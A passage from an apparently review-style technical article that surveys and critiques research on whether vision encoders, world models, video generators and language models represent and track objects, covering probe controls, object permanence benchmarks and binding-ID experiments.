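Full shuffling reduced the overlap of the individual outlines by about a fifth and that of the category outlines by about a ninth, as one would expect if the shuffled part mainly concerned objects. But the team does not report shuffling an equally large, unrelated part of the vectors, as Liu and Chen did in their study of physical prediction, so some of the reduction may come from disturbing the vectors at all. In the injection test, the outlines may have supplied information that the network lacked, so the improvement shows that a new layer can use the added signal, not that the original network relied on its own signal.

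The researchers are more cautious in their list of limitations than in their summary. In the summary, they describe the signal as actively guiding attention. Their evidence is a correlation between the probe's scores and the next layer's attention weights, which was 0.16 and 0.20 in the middle layers they show and so accounts for only 3% to 4% of the variation. In the limitations, they acknowledge that they haven't established a causal relationship between object binding and performance on later tasks, and that the clean split into two parts is a simplification. The limitations are right, because the experiment shows that the shuffled part of the vector matters but not that it matters because it represents objects.

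### Grouping weakens with distance

Two random patches from the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by treating nearby patches as one object. In the preprint *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) examines how much of the result this explains. Singal applies the same type of probe to DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, trains it on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, and measures how the probability that it answers "same" changes with the distance between two patches of one object.

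The probability falls quickly at first and then levels off, following

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c.

Here c is the level at which the curve flattens, a is the height of the part that fades with distance, and λ is the distance over which that part shrinks to about 37% of its size. For DINOv3 on COCO, another collection of labelled photographs, Singal found λ ≈ 5.5 patches and c ≈ 0.43. The closest pairs had an average probability of 0.69, which gives a ≈ 0.34 if they are about 1.5 patches apart.

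For two patches of a mug that are 2 patches apart, the formula gives an average probability of 0.34 × e^(−2/5.5) + 0.43 = 0.24 + 0.43 = 0.67. For two that are 11 patches apart, it gives 0.34 × e^(−2) + 0.43 = 0.05 + 0.43 = 0.48. The average probability falls below one half at a separation of about nine patches. Beyond that, the probe on average rates two patches of one object as more likely to belong to different objects than to the same one.

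Object size makes little difference once the distance between patches is fixed. On ADE20K, pairs 10 to 15 patches apart had an average probability between 0.54 and 0.59 in every size group, from objects of 8 to 16 patches to those of more than 64. But large objects contain more distant pairs, so the probe correctly grouped 97.5% of pairs on objects of 2 to 4 patches and only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more. On the same network, the probe may group the patches of a distant mug but fail to connect the two ends of a nearby table, and a single overall accuracy hides this difference.

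CLIP produced a similar curve, with λ ≈ 7.6 and c ≈ 0.42. MAE showed hardly any signal, with an AUC of 0.54. AUC is the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so 0.5 is chance.

Singal doesn't present the decline as surprising, since neighbouring patches tend to look alike and any probe that detects similarity will favour them. The argument depends more on the level c, which distance doesn't explain. But c is hard to interpret alone, because the formula covers only pairs from the same object. If pairs from different objects also had an average probability near 0.43 at long range, c would contain no information about objects. It also varies widely between layers of the same network. In DINOv2 it fell from 0.53 about a quarter of the way through to nearly zero at the end, although Singal calls the comparison of layers preliminary.

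### Two mugs, a handle and a hidden edge

Singal's most informative result is that the probe more often confuses objects of the same class. When two patches lay on separate objects of the same class, such as two mugs, the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to give the correct answer, "different", than when the objects belonged to different classes. The gap was 12.6 points after matching the pairs on distance and 13.1 after matching them on object size. A simple rule based on vector similarity had a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so similarity alone doesn't account for the confusion. On COCO, the gap was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches.

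According to Singal, the level c reflects class, so the signal has a local part that fades with distance and a weaker part that groups things by kind. The class gap is well supported, but its link to c is not. If the class effect were the part that doesn't fade, it should stay strong on large objects, but it is concentrated on small ones. Singal replies that beyond a certain range little grouping is left for class to distort, but this is hard to reconcile with the claim that c doesn't change with distance. The main support for the link is that c and the class gap tend to rise and fall together across layers, but only four layers were measured in each network.

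The study also tested parts, a case on which philosophical accounts of objects disagree. The probe grouped a patch on a part, such as a mug's handle, with a patch on the rest of the object as often as it grouped two patches within the whole. This fits the view that a handle is part of the mug and not a separate thing. But the probe learned from outlines that people drew around whole objects, which normally include the parts, so the grouping may come from the labels as much as from the network.

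The probe scored 8 to 10 points higher on partly hidden objects than on fully visible ones, but the partly hidden objects in ADE20K tend to be larger and nearer the centre of the picture. After Singal matched the objects on size, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 points in DINOv2.

Huang and colleagues did find that occlusion makes binding harder. When they lowered the camera in computer-generated scenes so that the objects hid more of each other, the share of binding information they could recover from DINOv2-Large fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. This is compatible with Singal's result because the studies measured different things. Singal tested whether visible patches of one object go together, while Huang and colleagues tested whether they could recover which colour goes with which shape from an average of the network's patch vectors. A network could correctly group the visible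 patches of a half-hidden mug even if the average mixed up the mug's colour with that of the bowl in front.

### Controls for a probe study

These results show that nearness, size or category can easily be mistaken for a representation of objects. A sound probe study needs several controls because each excludes a different explanation.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of same and different pairs | The probe gains by always giving the commoner answer |
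| Pairs matched on distance | It treats nearby patches as one object |
| Objects matched on size | An effect of occlusion or class is really an effect of size |
| Different objects of the same class | It recognises categories |
| A similarity baseline | It detects only that two patches look alike |
| Several probe families | The result comes from one choice of formula |
| Random labels | The probe is flexible enough to learn almost any rule |
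| An untrained network | The architecture alone produces the result |

Li, Salehi and colleagues compared several probe families and included similarity baselines. As printed, the formulas for those baselines subtract the similarity and train only a constant, so similar patches would score lower than dissimilar ones. If this is more than a misprint, the baselines were too easy to beat. Singal's baseline tunes a threshold on similarity and is easier to trust. Singal also used balanced pairs and matching, and repeated the distance measurement with three probe families. The decline appeared with all three, but in DINOv3 its size ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 across probes. The evidence that a decline exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular value of λ.

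Neither study reports a control task with random labels, in which researchers train the same probe on labels that follow an arbitrary rule. For IsSameObject, they could sort patches into several hundred types by appearance, assign each type to a random group, and label two patches "same" if their types share a group. The network's training would not have prepared it to represent this rule. If the probe learned the rule nearly as well as the real relation and applied it successfully to new images, its success with real objects would be better evidence of the probe's ability to learn than of what the network represents. A high score on the real labels and a low one on the random labels would be much better evidence that the network represents which patches belong to the same object.

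This control matters especially for the full quadratic probe. Each patch vector in DINOv2-Large has 1,024 numbers, so a symmetric matrix W has more than half a million adjustable weights, while the diagonal version has 1,024. Testing on new images rules out simple memorisation of the training images, and the penalty on large weights and the good performance of the simpler probes reduce the concern. But none of these checks measures how many arbitrary rules a probe of this size could learn.

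Matching affects probe results more than one might expect. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) compares only patches that lie on objects of the same category in the same image. Even among these pairs, nearness alone separates same-object from different-object pairs with an AUC of 0.79 on COCO. To remove this cue, the study includes equal numbers of both kinds of pair at every offset, such as three patches down and one across, which reduces the AUC from nearness to chance. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) also tests only pairs within a category, because most other pairs can be told apart by category alone.

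### Object identity, or nearness and class?

In *Objects as Addresses*, the similarity of patch vectors in eight trained networks still separated individuals after exact matching, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.63, so the signal isn't only local coherence plus class. The effect is small, but the study trained no probe, and a quadratic probe might recover more from the same vectors. The best measures from inside attention heads reached 0.62 to 0.81 on held-out photographs. MAE was among the strongest networks on these measures, which suggests that it does distinguish individuals in photographs, but mainly in its attention, which a probe on patch vectors doesn't measure.

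The study explains this with what it calls an attention address, the average position from which a patch takes information in a given attention head. Patches on the same zebra tend to share an address even if they look different, while patches on a second zebra have another. In photographs of several people, DINOv2's addresses distinguished a head and torso belonging to the same person from a head and torso belonging to different people, among other such pairs, with an AUC of 0.94. The same measure was close to chance when the researchers replaced the network's attention with a rule that favoured nearby patches, or with attention from another image. A related measure was close to chance in an untrained network.

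This also changes the interpretation of the identical cars. Li, Salehi and colleagues found that the patch vectors of DINOv2-Large lose the distinction between identical objects in later layers. In a smaller version of DINOv2, a head in layer 10 of 12 still distinguished pixel-identical copies of a zebra. Some heads may therefore keep the distinction after it becomes hard to find in the patch vectors as a whole.

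In *Objects as Addresses*, the researchers altered one patch on person A in each of 215 images so that its query in a single head targeted the region that a patch on person B would target. Attention to B minus attention to A rose from −0.50 to 0.22. Random changes of equal size, a control that the shuffling experiment lacked, left the difference at −0.49. But two later heads that also distinguish individuals still attended more to A, so the edit redirected one head without changing which person the network as a whole grouped the patch with.

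IsSameObject is best read as mostly local coherence and class, with some information about individual objects. Singal's results show that nearness and category can produce much of the 90.2% accuracy, so it isn't a safe measure of object identity. The tests with exact matching show that nearness and category can't produce all of the signal.

Even this information about individuals may be only their location, which separates two mugs in one photograph but wouldn't identify either of them later. When the researchers edited the picture to move one zebra copy, its address shifted by 4.7 patches on average, while the other copy's address shifted by about one. The address indicates where a zebra is in the current image, so it would not reveal whether two identical zebras had swapped places between one image and the next.

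## Tests of whether world models keep track of objects over time

A system can notice that two identical zebras have swapped places only if it remembers where each one was. A robot needs the same kind of memory to keep track of a mug that has left its camera's view. *Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) compares two designs for such a memory: a learned map of the surroundings and a list with one record per object.

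### Blocks in a simulated room

The test uses a simulated room whose floor is a grid of cells. Six blocks, each a different colour, slide across the floor and bounce off the walls while an agent moves around with a camera that shows part of the room. For 70 steps, each memory receives information from the camera images and the agent's actions. For the next 70, it receives only the actions and must predict each block's cell at every step. A prediction is correct only if it gives the exact cell, so random guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

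The learned map is FloWM, a world model from *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026). It covers the floor around the agent with a grid of 33 × 33 cells, each holding 256 learned features. FloWM keeps five copies of the map, one for each built-in velocity: zero, and one cell per step in each of four directions. At every step, it shifts each copy by that copy's velocity and corrects all five for the agent's movement, so the features that describe a block move with it even when it is out of the camera's view. A learned operation then mixes the copies, so these features can change direction when the block bounces.

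The other memory is a tracker that stores each block's position and velocity as numbers. It uses a standard Kalman filter, which moves each estimate forward at its current velocity and corrects it when a new measurement arrives. The tracker contains no trained networks. Instead, the simulator acts as an oracle, supplying true information that a real system would have to work out. It gives the tracker the outline of every visible block, its position with a small error, and the location of the walls. During scoring, it also provides the true identities that link records to blocks.

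FloWM does not store positions as numbers, so McMillen and Yilmaz trained two kinds of probe to read them from its map. The single-cell probe takes one cell at a time and has 1,282 weights per colour. The convolutional probe takes the whole map at once and has about 7 million weights per colour, more than half as many as FloWM has. The single-cell probe located 95.7% of blocks inside the camera's field of view, and the convolutional probe located 96.5%. For blocks outside the field of view, the figures were 66.1% and 88.6%.

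The tracker found 90.8% of the blocks that were out of view, beating FloWM by 2 points when FloWM was tested with the convolutional probe and by 25 points with the other probe. About a quarter of the convolutional probe's successes must rely on neighbouring cells or nonlinear combinations of features. For those blocks, the map contains the information, but not in a simple form in the block's own cell. The 2-point lead means little because McMillen and Yilmaz had to rebuild the convolutional probe, and their version scored 90% overall, compared with the 96% FloWM's developers had reported.

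During the second 70 steps, FloWM scored 8 points higher on blocks that the camera would have seen than on blocks out of view, even though it receives no images in that period. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute this to a step in which FloWM renders its predicted frame and writes it back into the visible part of its map. This step adds no information about where the blocks are, so blocks out of view are the fairer test of memory.

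The difference was much larger when McMillen and Yilmaz let the blocks move in ways that FloWM's five velocities don't cover. The table shows the percentage of out-of-view blocks that each memory found.

| Memory | One cell per step along one axis | Diagonal | Two cells per step on some axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloWM as released | 72.7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| FloWM fine-tuned on the new motions | 39.1 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
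| Tracker, allowed speeds 0 and 1 | 89.9 | 93.1 | 4.9 |
| Tracker, allowed speeds 0, 1 and 2 | 91.0 | 94.1 | 93.9 |

The tracker handles diagonal motion because of how it stores velocity, more than because it keeps one record per object. It rounds a block's speed on each axis to an allowed value, so it can represent a diagonal as one cell on both axes. None of FloWM's copies shifts diagonally, and fine-tuning didn't teach the mixing operation to compensate. Four more copies would cover the diagonals. The tracker failed just as badly on faster blocks until the researchers refitted its allowed speeds.

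Separate records do take less memory. The tracker's memory is 14 kilobytes and grows with the number of blocks, while FloWM's is 5.6 megabytes and grows with the area of the map times the number of velocities. Covering all 24 velocities in the new videos would need 25 copies of the map. However, FloWM also renders images from its map, which the tracker can't do.

The oracles limit what the comparison shows about objects because the tracker receives a scene already divided into objects, as in Liu and Chen's study. Its accuracy also depends on knowing which speeds are possible. Without rounding, a one-pixel error in the measured positions reduced its score in the original setting from 93.7% to 47.1%. After long gaps, FloWM found 30% of the blocks that the camera had seen only once, while the tracker found almost none. FloWM seems to infer a block's direction from one image, though McMillen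 and Yilmaz haven't identified the cue.

### The ball in Breakout and Pong

FloWM has a built-in map, but many world models do not. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two models that learn to simulate Atari games for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete codes and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise from a random image. Zhang trained probes on 10,000 frames of Breakout and 10,000 of Pong to read the positions of the ball and paddles, using the positions in the games' memory as the correct answers.

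The probes are scored by R², where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. In Breakout, linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, and its vertical position with an R² of 0.58 and 0.57. Probes on both models scored above 0.99 for the paddle and the game score, but so did a probe on the raw pixels. By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, then, only the ball's position may be something the models learned.

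Even for the ball, the control is not very convincing. The probe on raw pixels scored −1.31 on horizontal position, far worse than guessing the average, which suggests that it overfitted its training frames. A better-regularised probe might recover more from the pixels. In IRIS, the part that turns frames into codes already scored 0.83 and the transformer that predicts added only 0.02, so that result is mainly about perception. The probes also read one frame at a time, so they don't test whether either model keeps information about a ball that is out of view.

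Zhang also pushed IRIS's internal activity along the direction a probe had found and measured how much the predictions changed. Larger pushes produced larger changes, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. But Zhang measured only the size of the change and doesn't report pushes in random directions as a control. A more informative test would be to push along the direction for "ball further right" and check whether the ball moves right in the predicted frame.

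### Faithful latent models

A probe on a single frame can't reveal whether a model predicts well from what it represents. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define a standard for this. Let f be the true rule by which action a changes the environment's state s, and f̂ the model's learned dynamics. Let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s. The model is faithful if it meets two conditions:

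- f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state and action.
- Different states of the environment always have different latent states.

For a mug, the first condition means that encoding the scene and then predicting the effect of a push gives the same latent state as pushing the mug and then encoding the result. To measure this, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider encode the start of an episode, roll the latent state forward under the recorded actions, and compare the prediction with the encoding of the real observations at that point. They call the R² between the two "latent rollout consistency". A model that gave every scene nearly the same latent state could also score well, so they check the second condition with probes that decode the physical state.

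The experiments tested three models on simple control tasks, with each model trained once on images and once on the simulator's true state variables. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict reward. TD-MPC2 learns from reward without reconstructing anything. LeWM learns only to predict its own latent states, and a separate planner then uses it to choose actions. The table covers CartPole, in which a cart must swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. Velocity error is relative to a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

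| Model and input | Consistency after 10 steps | After 30 steps | Reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 | 2.3% |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 | 1.2% |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 | 0.7% |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 | 1.8% |
| LeWM, one image plus true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 | 1.3% |

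The last two rows show that better prediction doesn't always bring higher reward. TD-MPC2 solved the task, and velocity could be decoded from its latent state with little error, but its rollouts were almost useless after 30 steps. LeWM predicted far better but failed the task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that TD-MPC2's policy and value networks compensate for its poor dynamics. LeWM has no such networks, and accurate prediction over 30 steps isn't enough to plan a whole swing-up.

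The researchers conclude that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. This conclusion fits the results for models trained on images, but LeWM with true state inputs is nearly an exception on CartPole. The comparison also favours LeWM, because the researchers measured consistency on episodes of random actions, and half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same random policy. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own attempts at the task, so some of the test situations may have differed from their training data.

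Training on images made prediction worse for all three. Across the tasks, probes usually recovered positions with little error whether or not a model was trained on images. Velocities were much harder to recover from the models trained on images, as expected, since a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. But missing velocity is only part of the problem, because supplying the true velocities raised TD-MPC2's consistency after 10 steps from 29.6% to 80.8% but lowered DreamerV3's from 63.8% to 37.9%.

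The researchers passed CartPole's five true state variables through fixed, invertible layers that scrambled them without losing information. LeWM's planner solved the task with no layers or one, but failed with two or three. An invertible recoding leaves perfect prediction possible in principle, as the formal argument about the two blocks shows, but it can make the dynamics much harder to learn in practice.

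These tasks concern state and dynamics and don't test whether a model divides the world into objects. Invertibly recoding a model's state doesn't change how faithful the model is, so a perfectly faithful model could store the cart and the pole in any invertible mixture.

### Surprise at impossible events

Video models let researchers test for objects without choosing state variables in advance. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) adapted the looking-time method from infant research to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. Researchers show the model a possible and an impossible video that differ in one event. In the impossible one, for instance, a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears. The researchers measure the error between the model's predicted features and the video's actual features, which stands in for an infant's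 surprise. The pair counts as correct if the error is larger for the impossible video. V-JEPA scored above chance without training on any of the test sets.

Xie and Alanwar obtained a score of 84.2% for one size of V-JEPA 2 on the 2019 version of IntPhys, a set of such pairs. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *IntPhys 2*, which has more complex scenes and covers permanence, solidity, continuous motion and the constancy of an object's properties. Most of the models they tested in 2025 scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while people were nearly perfect.

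A high score is evidence about objects only if the impossible event itself causes the extra error. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, using videos of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the sphere stops at platform height in one video and falls further in another. Stopping is physically possible only on the platform, and falling further only over the gap. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both settings, so the model would have appeared to expect the possible outcome in a test that used only gaps, but the impossible one in a test that used only platforms.

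The error also can't be used to detect impossible events. A threshold chosen on separate scenes classified 80.7% of the gap videos correctly but only 27.1% of the platform videos, and it flagged about 69% of all normal events as impossible. In other videos, repeating a single frame gave a higher average error than the original clip, although nothing impossible happens in a still picture.

V-JEPA 2 may still contain some of the relevant information. Linear probes on its encoder distinguished possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with 57.9% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for VideoMAE 2, a model that learns by reconstructing hidden pixels. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) compares closely related encoders layer by layer. In addition to ordinary probes, it uses probes that keep the patches separate, because averaging the patches can hide where and when something happens.

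Averaging is also a problem for surprise scores. Xie and Alanwar filmed an object impossibly leaving a closed hand, and found that V-JEPA 2's error followed the amount of motion and never the moment that people rated as surprising. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes measuring the error only at the time and place of the violation, and applies this method to V-JEPA models trained on various videos, including footage recorded from young children's viewpoint.

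Xie and Alanwar tested permanence more directly. They rendered a ball moving along a row, hid that row, and had V-JEPA 2's predictor fill in the missing features. Then they checked whether the prediction was closer to the encoder's features for a scene with the ball or for one without it. Immediately after the ball disappeared, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases, but about a quarter of a second later this had fallen to 0%. The predictor did better when the ball had stopped before it was hidden, averaging 41% from half a second onwards, but copying the last visible features would have given 97% or more.

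These figures overstate the loss in one respect, because the prediction still differed measurably from those for scenes that had never contained a ball. They also depend on how much of the rest of the picture is visible. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the rest, as in V-JEPA 2's original training, one of the three model sizes kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. This may be because a predictor with plenty of visible surroundings fills the gap from those instead of from earlier frames.

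### Events that continue out of sight

A world model needs to remember hidden objects and also keep track of how they change while hidden. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tests whether video generators continue a process that the viewer can't see. Each of its 225 tasks starts with an image and an instruction describing a process, such as a jug pouring water into a glass. Partway through the video, the model has to block the view, turn off the light or turn the camera away, and then show the scene again. In the jug example, the water level should have risen by then.

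Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, evaluated the videos that contained both the requested process and the requested interruption. A video succeeded only if the process continued and obeyed physics, and the rest of the scene stayed consistent.

| Model | Success | Process continued | Scene consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 (Google) | 8.7% | 17.4% | 66.5% |
| Sora 2 Pro (OpenAI) | 8.1% | 13.1% | 69.7% |
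| Wan 2.2 | 0.9% | 7.7% | 58.4% |
| Genie 3 (Google DeepMind) | 0.0% | 2.9% | 27.3% |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.2% |

HY-WorldPlay, which lets a user steer the camera, had the most consistent scenes because it froze them. A benchmark that checked only whether things stayed the same would have ranked it first. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in VMem, a model with a built-in memory. It recalled the first frame well but didn't advance the process.

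Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro seem able to simulate many of these processes when nothing is hidden, continuing the process in 84.6% of videos on average and succeeding in 46.2%. Ma and colleagues report averages of 17.4% and 12.4% when the view is interrupted. These don't match the separate scores in the table, which average about 15% and 8%, but the drop is large either way. When assessing whether the process had continued, the automatic judge agreed with human raters slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other.

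Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, ran a larger test with 23 models and 9,600 videos. In one example, a cat jumps onto a bed while the camera is pointed elsewhere, so it should be on the bed when the camera returns. The benchmark first checks whether the target left the view and came back clearly enough to judge, which happened in only 2,073 videos. Many generators kept the target in view, so their videos couldn't test whether it persisted. The target left and returned in 3.3% of Kling 2.6's videos, compared with 73% for Gen3C, which builds a 3D record of the scene from an existing video.

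When the target did come back, most models scored between 0.55 and 0.70 on whether it was in the right state. The best score based on a reasonable number of videos was 0.695, from HappyHorse 1.0. These scores are the average probabilities that an AI judge gave to the correct answers to yes-or-no questions, not success rates, so a completely unsure judge would produce 0.5. This helps explain why they look so much better than the results of Ma and colleagues, who required a video to pass every check.

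Lu and colleagues conclude that when the camera returns to a target, current models show it in the state it was in when the camera left. But the models scored higher on events in which the target moved somewhere else than on events in which it changed in place, for example by folding or tipping over. A model that froze everything should get both types wrong. The researchers suggest that the models have learned more about how things move than about how they transform, which seems plausible but needs a separate test.

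Larger models weren't reliably better. In one family, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.62 as the model grew from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. *LiveWorld* (2026), an architecture designed for the problem, hasn't solved it so far either. It separates the part that advances the hidden world from the part that renders the view, and it scored 0.60 in the tests by Lu and colleagues.

Results for newer generators are sparse. *OPIS* (2026), a benchmark of memory for several objects, gives detailed examples for a few. Wan 3.0 scored 26.4 overall on a home scene in which a cat, a coffee table and the sofa area had vanished after 9.8 seconds. Seedance 2.0 scored 41.9 on another scene, where the dining room stayed recognisable but several chairs and small objects on the table changed. One scene is too few to judge either model, but these examples show that newer generators can still lose or alter objects.

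### Why the tests disagree

Each kind of test examines a different part of a system, so a model can pass one and fail another without any contradiction.

| Test | What passing it shows | How a system can pass without tracking objects | How it can fail despite holding the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The information is in the latent state | The probe computes the answer from other cues | The probe is too weak or reads the wrong part |
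| Latent rollout | The dynamics predict what the encoder will produce | The encoder leaves the objects out | Small errors grow over many steps |
| Surprise score | Prediction error is higher for one video than for another | Motion or appearance causes the difference | Other errors hide the effect |
| Reward | The whole agent does its task | The task doesn't require it, or a learned policy compensates | The planner is poor |
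| Generated video | The visible outcome is right | The prompt implies how the event ends | The model never moves the camera away |

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider produced some of these disagreements deliberately. They replaced the learned model for CartPole with the true simulator and added noise to one part at a time. Noise in the dynamics made rollouts and reward worse, though probes still decoded the state perfectly. Noise in the encoder made rollouts collapse, but decoding stayed good and reward could remain high. Reward can be high despite poor long-range prediction because a planner that gets a new observation every few steps can tolerate errors that would ruin a long rollout.

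The same reasoning explains why Xie and Alanwar could recover information about a ball hidden in a closed box from V-JEPA 2's encoder but not from its predictor's output. The encoder only has to retain information from before the box closed, whereas the predictor has to use that information to fill in the hidden region.

Xie and Alanwar also tested whether training the predictor to keep track of hidden objects would improve its surprise score. After 3,000 training steps on scenes in which a ball enters a box, the share of scenes in which the predictor kept the ball rose from 5% to 100%, and its IntPhys score rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. Training on scenes without boxes also raised the IntPhys score, but the predictor still lost the ball in every scene. For these models, a better benchmark score is therefore not evidence of better object permanence.

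### Two blocks of the same colour

Almost all of these tests would count replacing an object with an identical one as a success. In the main tests by McMillen and Yilmaz, each block had its own colour, so colour was enough to identify it. An additional experiment came closer to testing identity, because most of its videos contained several blocks of the same colour, and the tracker had to match each new sighting to the right record.

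The researchers replaced the tracker's built-in rule for bounces with one trained to reduce the error in predicted positions. They expected any system without an oracle to need a learned rule. The tracker matched 16.3% of sightings to the wrong block's record with the exact built-in rule, 17.5% with no rule, and between 19% and 26% with the learned rule. Training for prediction therefore made the tracker worse at telling blocks apart.

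The learned rule often stopped a record at the wall. Suppose a block near the wall is equally likely to be one cell further on or one cell back. Guessing either position gives an average squared error of 2 (0 half the time and 4 the other half). Guessing the middle always gives an error of 1, so it is the better prediction, even though the block is never there. The stopped record then falls behind its block and can start following the next one that passes. McMillen and Yilmaz changed the training objective after seeing early results and treat the experiment only as a diagnosis, but it identifies a way training for accurate prediction can interfere with tracking which object is which.

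## Tests of whether language and vision-language models keep properties with the right object

A system can also mix up the properties of different objects within a single image or sentence. If an image shows a red square and a blue circle, a model may register all four properties and still report a blue square. Text-only language models and vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, both have to solve this binding problem. Researchers have studied how they do it by editing the internal activity that seems to hold the pairing of properties with objects.

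### Swapping the tags of two countries

This line of research began with text. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) told LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city each lives in. They proposed that the model gives the two members of a pair matching tags, called binding IDs. Each tag is a vector added to the model's representation of the word, so for the k-th pair, the activity is f(country) + b(k) at the country's name and g(person) + c(k) at the person's name. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose tag matches his.

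If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. Let Δ = b(2) − b(1). Feng and Steinhardt estimated Δ by averaging the difference between second and first countries over 500 samples, so that anything specific to particular countries cancels out. They then added Δ at the first country and subtracted it at the second:

f(France) + b(1) + Δ = f(France) + b(2)

f(Thailand) + b(2) − Δ = f(Thailand) + b(1)

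France now has the tag that matches Bob's, so the model should answer "Paris" for Bob and "Bangkok" for Alice, although the text hasn't changed. The table shows how often the answer still matched the text.

| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
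| Same edit to the countries, random direction | 98% | 100% |

A model guessing between two countries would be right about half the time, so scores near zero mean the answers reversed. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairing. The tags are also fairly general. In a version with three people, tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for tags from the three-person task itself and 31% for random vectors. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

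Adding a tag works only because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each word. If the model added everything into one vector, the sum f(France) + b(1) + f(Thailand) + b(2) would be the same no matter which country had which tag. The tensor product that Greff and colleagues describe avoids this by multiplying each description by its tag.

### Longer lists

Feng and Steinhardt tested only two or three pairs at a time. Later studies concluded that the models were using position, such as "the second pair", to find the answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and showed in *Mixing Mechanisms* that this explanation fails for longer lists.

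Their method is easiest to see with four pairs. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In another text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the model's activity at the end of this other text and inserted it at the end of the original. The new answer depends on what the inserted activity contains:

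- If it contains the position of the pair, the answer is "jam", which is second in the original.
- If it contains the name "Ann", the answer is "ale", which Ann loves in the original.
- If it contains a pointer to the answer word, the answer is "pie".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and found that models mix all three. With 20 groups of words, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's behaviour, and many other answers came from neighbouring groups. The positional mechanism weakens gradually as entities are added, rather than failing at a particular number. Earlier studies had already found weaker evidence for it with seven entities.

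The other mechanisms compensate, and which of them matters more depends on word order. A language model reads from left to right, so in "Tim loves tea" its activity at "tea" can include information about Tim, but its activity at "Tim" can't include information about tea. The model can therefore use the lexical mechanism to answer "What does Tim love?", but it needs the pointer to answer "Who loves tea?" A formula that combined the three mechanisms predicted Gemma's distribution of answers with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only position scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming that every answer was equally likely.

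Reliance on position can also make a model fail on lists longer than those it was trained on. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues trained a small transformer on texts of up to eight coloured shapes. A short example would be "red circle, green triangle; the circle is item A, the triangle is item B; which item is red?" The model's accuracy was perfect with up to eight shapes but averaged 37.2% on longer lists.

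Buzeta and colleagues traced the failure to the network's reliance on position. To link "red" with "circle", it separately registered that each word was in the first pair, then matched the two positions. Probes could not easily read a shape's colour at the word for that shape, so the network could answer correctly without representing "red circle" as a unit. The researchers then trained it further on pictures of the shapes and on a mixture of pictures and text. Its accuracy on longer texts rose to 69.5%, and it now copied each colour to the word for the matching shape. They attribute this to the pictures, in which an object can appear anywhere, making position in the sequence a poor guide. Training on a wider range of positions explains part of the gain, because adding meaningless filler to the texts raised accuracy to 57.5% without any pictures.

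### Tags for places in an image

A vision-language model usually has a vision encoder, which turns an image into patch vectors, and a language model, which processes those vectors along with the text. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that one such model, Qwen2-VL-7B, uses an object's location as its tag. The model was shown an image of several objects and had to complete a caption that described all but one of them. In the middle layers, activity at the end of the caption represented the location of the undescribed object. In later layers, it represented the object's colour and shape, as if the model had used the location to look them up.

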